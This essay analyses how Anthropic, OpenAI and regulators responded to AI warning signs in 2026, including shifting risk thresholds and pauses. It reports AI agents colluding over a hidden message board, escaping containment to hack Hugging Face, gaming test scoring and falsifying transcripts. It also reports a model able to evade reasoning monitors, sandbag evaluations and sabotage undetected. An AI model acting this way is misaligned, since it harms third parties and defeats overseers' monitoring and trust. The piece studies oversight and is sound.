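Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. They cover released models and the most important internal ones, and assess overall risk as well as what the models can do. Anthropic must acknowledge when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rival models, and must explain why the benefits justify going ahead. The board and the trust must approve any argument that depends heavily on what rivals are doing. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, and its contents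 list includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment.

The other addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had only moderate confidence in meeting the target date of 1 January 2027, but completed the work on 6 October 2026. Goals like this can drive preparation before the evidence is clear, but they are less useful as a check on the company because Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result.

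### The argument over the pause

Karnofsky's defence is that public goals work when a company can reach them. The filters succeeded, he argues, because the policy gave people in many departments a shared, achievable target. Preparation for the higher levels stalled because the targets were so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope for more time. Karnofsky also thought it better to admit early that no company would pause alone than to abandon the promise at the last moment.

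Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, began with a rather negative view of the policy and became more positive. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible alarm, whereas a report that describes high risk and then justifies going ahead would probably attract less attention. But they had never thought a pause likely, partly because of an escape clause. The policy's first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and the second extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

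They concluded that honesty about these limits was better than a commitment the company would not keep. They also thought Anthropic could have made further commitments without harming itself, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, critics objected more sharply. Some recalled Anthropic employees telling them that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus before the Sirens. They argued that a promise the company can rewrite whenever it likes is not a commitment. Others said the change was not an ordinary revision, because the promise to stop had been the main reason for having the policy. One critic complained that people were ignoring financial interests. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

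Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always had the right to revise its policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for giving the wrong impression. Karnofsky also thought that an entirely new kind of policy was always likely to change fundamentally, and that few critics had specified who promised what. Critics said that a company unable to restrain itself should campaign loudly for regulation. Another commenter answered that the new policy did help, by setting out what the whole industry would need to do to keep risks low.

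The critics have the better case about the past, because a reader of version 2.2 could reasonably have taken a "public commitment" at face value, and an escape clause in a footnote was not enough to correct that impression. But once the company no longer intended to keep the promise, Karnofsky's case for changing it is stronger, since leaving it in place would have misled regulators who relied on it. Even so, the change gives outsiders reason to discount the company's next promise, including any promise to take small steps early.

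### Steps without a scale

Threshold policies give companies a few large steps, while evidence usually builds up gradually. Adding more levels would not by itself solve this. Microsoft's four levels, from low to critical, also describe how much a model can do rather than how sure the company is of that assessment.

In practice, companies improvise the missing steps. Anthropic's 2024 policy turned one threshold into a checkpoint. On reaching it, the company would test more and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them yet. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might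 sabotage the company's work, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

That was a sensible graduated response, but the threshold did not require it, so a company under commercial pressure could have skipped it. Bank examiners were in a similar position when they had warnings but no duty to act on them.

Companies can keep a single public threshold and still add a step below it. They could require that, whenever they can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, they start the preparations that take longest, pay for a better test and set a date for the next decision. Anthropic seems open to something like this. Its current policy says it may be sensible to add thresholds for AI research that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding requirements attached. For misaligned AI, the policy already recommends a more thorough case for safety as the risk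 becomes harder to rule out.

The policies also have to cover the right dangers. Williams and Freund noted that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentioned hacking, which the company had previously kept under assessment without a formal threshold. Less than two months later, Anthropic restricted a model mainly because of its hacking ability.

### Thresholds that move

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the clearest case of a threshold that changed as models approached it. Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher standard in version 3.0 of its policy. The new threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

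In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms together normally make training nine times as effective each year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective in a year.

This is a much harder standard to meet than doubled productivity. Cotra (2026) estimates the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Computing power contributes to progress alongside better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those improvements, researchers' effective labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.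 Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times from internal models. If they are even roughly right, the company would have met the productivity standard well before the one it chose.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, changed the threshold again so that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if AI made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that there is no runaway if AI only makes up for slowing progress elsewhere. This is a good argument about speed, but a company whose AI does most of the research may lose track of its own work even at a steady pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a warning about such a loss of visibility from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing.

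The August Risk Report, which covered the situation on 15 July, put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to the private version, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the private evidence, argued in November that it had.

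On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. That wording is one of the best parts of the policy for a graduated response, because measures of AI progress lag behind the research that produces it. A company that waited for a clear trend would act late, as regulators did when they relied on bank capital.

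The announcement also partly supports Karnofsky's prediction that honest assessments would be easier once they no longer triggered a pause. But there are other explanations. A company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such risks, and meeting the threshold committed Anthropic mainly to security research, better monitoring of its own AI development and more reporting, much of which it had already planned.

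Companies should be able to correct a badly written threshold, and several of Anthropic's revisions fixed ambiguities. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from an attempt to avoid the threshold when a model is already close to it. As a simple safeguard, companies could assess the next few models under both the old and the new wording and publish both results. If a model falls below the threshold only under the new wording, readers would know that the change decided the result.

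### Companies as their own judges

At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to sell it. Anthropic has added more checks than most. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously, and lets the trust request an outside review.

Outside review has already made a difference. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim in its February 2026 report that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public report. But the trust had not asked for a review of the August report when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, which urged it to request one next time. METR's later review was voluntary, and its reviewers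 could publish only part of what they learned. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

Unless the trust asks for an outside review, the policy requires one only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for AI research. It is unclear whether this requirement now applies, because the November announcement was based on expected models. The day before, Anthropic had said that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On a literal reading, the company could have met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers the review. It would be better to require outside review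 as soon as the company can't rule out that the threshold has been met, because its own judgement matters most then.

Outsiders have had trouble establishing even who assesses catastrophic risks at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team, which did this work, in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

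### Competitors and the price of restraint

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its promises depend on rivals. Its 2025 policy allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger. Such clauses are reasonable for measures that achieve little when one company takes them alone, but they also create a risk that companies will point to each other's weaker safeguards and all loosen their own. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting Risk Reports like Anthropic's.

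Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both showed more restraint than their policies required or their arguments about competition suggested. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI acknowledged a competitive disadvantage and argued for common rules, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards caught up, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause.

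These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. They don't show that companies can sustain it for long, or that a company in a weaker position would do the same. The competition argument is also much stronger for long pauses, which may let a rival take the lead, than for smaller steps. No company loses a race because it runs another test, limits what its AI agents can access or tells the government about a worrying result. Companies could promise to take those steps at a low standard of evidence, whatever their rivals do, and make only the most burdensome measures depend on rivals' actions.

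## How the companies responded to warning signs in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Over the next eight months, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted, delayed or paused work on their most capable models several more times. These measures generally required companies to give up more than the filters of 2025 did, so they are a better test of what a company will sacrifice while the evidence is unclear. In each case it matters whether the company acted before it had proof, whether its response grew with the evidence, whether the measures came in time, and whether it later relaxed them for reasons it had stated.

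### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. Anthropic's safety policy had no threshold for hacking at the time, so the company relied on its own judgement.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The advance may therefore have been narrower than it first seemed, but it still justified some caution, because many organisations are slow to repair publicly known flaws, which attackers can exploit without finding new ones.

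A seven-month jump makes trends less reliable for estimating lead time. A developer who extrapolated the trend in April would have expected this level of skill around November and might have scheduled its safeguards for then. Shah and colleagues' assumption that capabilities grow without large jumps may still hold relative to computing power and research effort, but defenders have to plan in calendar time.

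On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic relaxed the restriction because it had a new safeguard, which is a better reason than that time had passed. The selected organisations had a head start of six to ten weeks. It is hard to say whether that was enough, because it depends on how many serious flaws they repaired and how exposed everyone else remained.

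### The signs before the Hugging Face break-in

In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests of their hacking ability. The company had seen signs of trouble for weeks, according to the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an AI agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared system, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May.

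In early July the agents' activity knocked out the shared system. The security team closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the system, but the people leading this work did not know that the agents had been using it as a message board. OpenAI then resumed the hacking tests. By 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

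This was a missed alarm that resembles what Ansoff called the mentality filter. OpenAI had observed the behaviour, but the people who could stop the tests saw an outage and a security problem, and missed the sign that models were working together to get around their restrictions. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. About six weeks passed between the first sightings and the break-in, which was plenty of time for a measure that required little effort.

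OpenAI already had such a measure in its monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This probably overstates what the earlier monitors would have done, because OpenAI improved their ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Even so, switching on the older monitors in late May would have been a sensible response to a weak signal.

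### What METR found

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway.

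The agents were trying to do well on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. If so, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive. The attack gained the agents nothing because they had misunderstood the scoring.

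METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. This matters for any graduated response because investigators rely on such records to judge how strong a warning sign is.

The investigation had important limits. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and could redact what METR published, although METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. The investigation didn't cover the earlier behaviour in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so METR can't tell us whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

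METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so a company would usually have to choose its first measures before it was finished.

The break-in was strong evidence that OpenAI's models, when many of them worked together, could find and exploit weaknesses across several real systems. It was weaker evidence about the products OpenAI sells. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public models could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But testing had itself become dangerous, because a company has to run models without those protections to find out what they can do.

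ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed hacks by their models. Those models already had internet access, by design or by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had escaped from a closed test. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in by OpenAI's models a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

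### How the break-in changed OpenAI's decisions

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and let some resume under new controls. The initial halt was drastic but easy to undo piece by piece. OpenAI also locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible.

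The company then shifted the burden of proof for the most serious alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which these alerts go to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This applies the cannot-rule-out standard on a small scale, and it makes sense under the cost-loss rule because a short pause in one training run causes little disruption and is reversible.

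OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. A company that monitors every run has less reason to argue about whether a particular run is dangerous enough to watch, but the added computing gives it more reason to drop the monitoring once memories of the incident fade.

### Astra, from suspicion to release

OpenAI also had reason to be cautious about Astra, a model it was preparing for release, because of the model's hacking ability. Astra was not involved in the break-in. The table shows how the evidence and the response developed.

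| Date in 2026 | Evidence | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Early tests and expert opinion; OpenAI can't rule out Critical hacking ability | Pauses Astra work that lacks stricter controls; monitors all use of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | Lessons from the break-in and the same suspicion about Astra | Discloses a two-week pause in some training; keeps its largest planned run on hold |
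| 28 August | New safety and security requirements are in place | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Harder tests and expert-led trials; Astra is Critical | Announces limits on its most advanced hacking functions |
| 3 September | Better results for the safeguards, but signs that Astra can evade monitoring | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI made the first decision unusually quickly. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after concluding, from tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and promised to involve government agencies and safety organisations in further testing. Most of these measures would have been useful even if Astra had turned out to be less capable.

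The responses also came late in one respect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, pointed out that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, so the company was improving its containment when it already had a model that might be very good at defeating it.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some reports misread this as the start of a pause, but some of the work had already resumed. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

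This pause had a limited effect on OpenAI's immediate business. Chief executive Sam Altman said the next models would still arrive soon and that the delay would affect later ones (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ["'Slamming on the brakes', OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks"]). But OpenAI reported substantial costs and research delays, and Liu notes that investors were already disappointed by the company's growth compared with Anthropic's.

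By 1 September the evidence was much stronger. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

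That move from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion took 25 days. In biology, Anthropic spent more than nine months at "cannot rule out" without reaching a firm conclusion. The difference probably has more to do with the type of danger than with the companies, since hacking is much easier to test safely. Hacking therefore suits a graduated response, because better evidence can arrive while the early measures are still in force.

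OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders later. Ordinary users got the model with stricter safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned these safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Such interruptions would be false alarms, and OpenAI said it would adjust the safeguards to reduce them.

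In OpenAI's tests of the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker can try many times, so OpenAI still needed the monitoring and the access limits.

In another test, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the test around the July incident and had also used lessons from that incident to improve Astra. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations that look different.

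The release also came with a new warning sign. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI noted that it had seen this mostly when it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company released the model and kept investigating.

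That was defensible, since a model that is able to evade monitors may not tend to do so. But monitoring was one of the main safeguards that justified the release, so this evidence should have counted for more than an ordinary weak signal. A cautious company would have stated in advance what further result would make it restrict the model again.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

If a model has Critical hacking ability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI expects to reach that level.

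OpenAI's response of 7 August fits the requirement for expected models quite well. OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, so the halting rule did not clearly apply. It strengthened its controls, paused the Astra work that did not meet them, and continued the rest.

The position after 1 September is less clear. By then, OpenAI had described many new controls and judged them sufficient for release. If those controls amount to a Critical standard, the company was free to continue, but it didn't identify any set of controls as that standard in its announcements between 7 August and 3 September. In 2025 it had said that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it still described an update as future work.

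I think OpenAI followed the purpose of the rule better than its wording. The rule exists to keep a company from developing a very dangerous model without adequate protection, and OpenAI delayed work for that reason. But most people who read "halt further development" in 2025 would have expected a full stop and a published standard. OpenAI instead decided what protection was adequate while it was working on the model.

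OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made this possible. When it came out, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the framework's sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how much assurance was enough, so the framework wasn't much of a commitment. The monitoring problem is an example. If OpenAI discovers that a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the framework requires OpenAI's case for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability. OpenAI had discovered such an ability in Astra, but without a stated level of assurance, outsiders can't tell whether its remaining safeguards were good enough.

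### The second pause

OpenAI was soon considering a broader slowdown. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) says Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival companies at a staff meeting reported on 11 September. Demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Training less would leave more computing power for customers, so safety might not be the only reason for a pause.

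Later that month OpenAI paused training on its own. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that a research model used only inside the company had taken advantage of a configuration error and gained limited internet access for a short time. In response, OpenAI stopped both training and testing its most capable models. OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months.

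The research model's escape seems to have been much smaller than the July break-in, but OpenAI's response was in some ways broader. That may have been justified, because OpenAI had added controls after July to prevent unauthorised internet access, and another failure was evidence that those controls were less reliable than it had thought. The same incident a year earlier, before those controls existed, would have justified a smaller response.

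The failure also casts some doubt on the decision of 28 August to restart the large training run. OpenAI resumed after judging that it had met its own requirements, but about four weeks later it again stopped training its most capable models. The failure may have had nothing to do with that run, but it suggests that a company should have outsiders test new containment before it relaxes a pause, not only afterwards.

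On 28 September OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had been one of the main causes of the July attack, so OpenAI recognised an early sign that it had previously missed. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, which gave the company another reason to appear careful.

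The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before they continue it. OpenAI resumed its own training three days later, on 1 October, with additional safeguards and no internet access for frontier models in training. These changes were relevant reasons to end the pause because they addressed the failure that caused it. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, so the safeguards were still incomplete.

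### Anthropic delays a model without an incident

In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted to improve security and alignment first. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI is overtaking people in one area after another and that developers need to slow down enough to steer it safely. The essay also proposes legislation along these lines. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

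The closest thing to a specific signal was Anthropic's announcement 20 days earlier that it expected to meet its threshold for AI research. When a measure takes time, a graduated response requires acting on such forecasts. But this also makes the response harder to judge, because no test result justified six weeks rather than three or twelve.

In December the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which would give society almost no extra time to prepare. The estimate seems plausible, since Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals are free to carry on.

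The delay could still help with the risks from Anthropic's own next model. If the company spends six weeks improving security and alignment before it begins pretraining, that model will have better protection at each later stage, even if the world reaches the same capabilities almost as soon as it would have without the delay. The estimate is a good reason not to count the delay as a meaningful pause in AI progress, but it doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile.

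Anthropic's separate pause on releasing new frontier models will last until the company's misuse filters improve. That is a clearer condition than the training delay has, with only an earliest end date in January. If the safety work isn't finished by then, Anthropic will have to decide whether to extend the delay.

### How the responses compare

Each response in the table is judged on what was known at the time. "Proof" means convincing evidence that the model had the dangerous capability or would use it.

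| Episode | Did the response come before proof? | Did it grow with the evidence? | Was it in time? | Did it ease for stated reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Partly; Anthropic acted before any outside review | Unclear; mostly one large step | Before general release, yes | Yes, new safeguards |
| Hugging Face break-in | No | Not until 19 July, then quickly | No | Yes, as each kind of work met new controls |
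| Astra | Yes | Yes | Before release, yes; for internal testing, only partly | Yes, though outsiders can't fully check the reasons |
| OpenAI's September pause | No, it followed further incidents | Yes | Too late for those incidents | Yes, additional safeguards |
| Anthropic's November delay | Yes | Unclear; it did not follow a particular test result | Too early to tell | Not yet eased |

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best example so far of a graduated response. OpenAI took reversible measures while it was unsure, looked for better evidence, and adopted restrictions aimed at the danger it found. The response to the signs before the July break-in was the weakest. The first useful measures in that case would have taken much less effort than anything OpenAI did about Astra.

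The two cases differ in how OpenAI found the signal. Astra's hacking scores came from planned tests, and the framework specified a level that the company had to assess. The message-board activity began during training runs, and the people who led the response to the outage in early July did not see its significance. OpenAI has since said it is strengthening its incident response plan with clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who must respond and who can approve a restart.

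### What five cases cannot show

These episodes come from two companies in a single year, and the companies themselves supplied most of the details. The July break-in also influenced how OpenAI handled Astra and made a second escape in September more alarming, so the episodes count as fewer than five independent tests.

Even five independent successes would be weak evidence that a company reliably responds well to warning signs, because a company that failed 45% of the time would still get five in a row right about 5% of the time. The actual record is worse, with one clear failure and one response too recent to judge.

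We also cannot observe what would have happened without the restrictions. If nobody uses Astra for a major attack, we will not know from that alone whether the safeguards worked or were unnecessary.

The companies' motives are hard to check as well. Liu quotes online critics who asked how anyone outside OpenAI could verify that it had finished its security work. Some suspected that "safety" could become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. There is no good evidence that this happened in August, and the documented break-in gave OpenAI an obvious reason to pause. But a shortage of computing power, a political meeting or a disappointing model could also make a pause more attractive, and outsiders can rarely distinguish these motives from concern about safety.

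Each of the five cases also concerns hacking, models that exceed their instructions, or the general pace of AI development. None shows how a company would respond if a warning about biological weapons stayed unresolved for a year, during which the pressure to relax its precautions would keep growing.

The biggest gap in the public record is how many warning signs the companies noticed and set aside. Companies announce their pauses, but a worrying result that they didn't act on usually stays private unless it leads to an incident. KSL reported that by late October, a review of its models' past activity had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. We don't know how many of those cases anyone at OpenAI had noticed at the time, so we can't calculate how often the company responds to a warning sign.

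## What regulators can do before the evidence is conclusive

A company can usually drop its own precautions when it likes, and outsiders can rarely check why it took them. A law can bind every developer at once, but it has to state how much evidence an official needs before using each power. Requiring proof for every power would make the regulator act as late as a company that waits for proof, while requiring no evidence would let officials shut down a useful model on a hunch.

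A law can avoid both problems by setting different standards for different powers. The table sorts the main powers by standard and lists where versions of these powers exist, though existing laws don't always use the standard in the middle column.

| Power | What the regulator should have to show | Where it exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents | Only that the model is large or widely used | EU, California and China; New York from January 2027 |
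| Demands for information or tests | A reason to suspect a danger | EU; in the US, mostly by agreement with the company |
| Conditions on release, such as access limits | A substantial probability of a specific danger | EU; China, mainly for content; the US, through export controls |
| Orders to withdraw a model or stop work on it | A higher probability, or a much larger possible loss | EU, for models on its market; the US in part, through export controls |

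Stronger measures require stronger evidence because mistakes do more harm. A report takes only some staff time, so a law can require one from every large developer, including those with harmless models. A mistaken order to withdraw a model can disrupt thousands of businesses that rely on it.

### The law in force

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a response ladder with legal force. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, even if there is no evidence that the particular model is dangerous.

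The later steps do require evidence. If a panel of independent scientists has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the European Commission a formal alert. The Commission can demand documents and test the model itself. If its tests lead to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". This wording is surprisingly loose for the harshest measure, though EU courts would also ask whether a milder one would have worked. The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules only since August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them.

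Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), the code asks them to define tiers of risk by what their models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They also have to estimate when their models might reach it, which gives authorities some lead time. Developers must report within two days any incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days any serious cybersecurity breach.

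California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law doesn't let the state order a test or stop a release. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to write a vague one.

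New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not include that ban.

The US federal government has mostly relied on cooperation. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June set up voluntary national security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). The White House finalised a framework for testing models in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Secrecy may stop test questions from leaking, but it also keeps outsiders from learning which results would lead to which response.

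The government had already shown in June that it could block access to a model within days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal charges if it did not keep Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic suspended access on 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5. Two weeks later the government let some US companies use Mythos, as Albergotti and Smith report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

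Officials acted quickly and relaxed the order in stages, as a graduated response should. But accounts of the evidence behind the order conflict. Mills writes that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that nobody had told Anthropic the reason for the order, and notes that the Pentagon had earlier flagged the company as a supply-chain risk. If Zafar is right, Anthropic had to guess what to fix, and other developers did not learn what to avoid.

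China requires more of AI providers before release than the US does. Under rules from August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment. The provider bears the burden of proof even without a warning sign, and has to show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values". However, Zhang and colleagues point out that Chinese rules mainly target content and security problems, not catastrophes.

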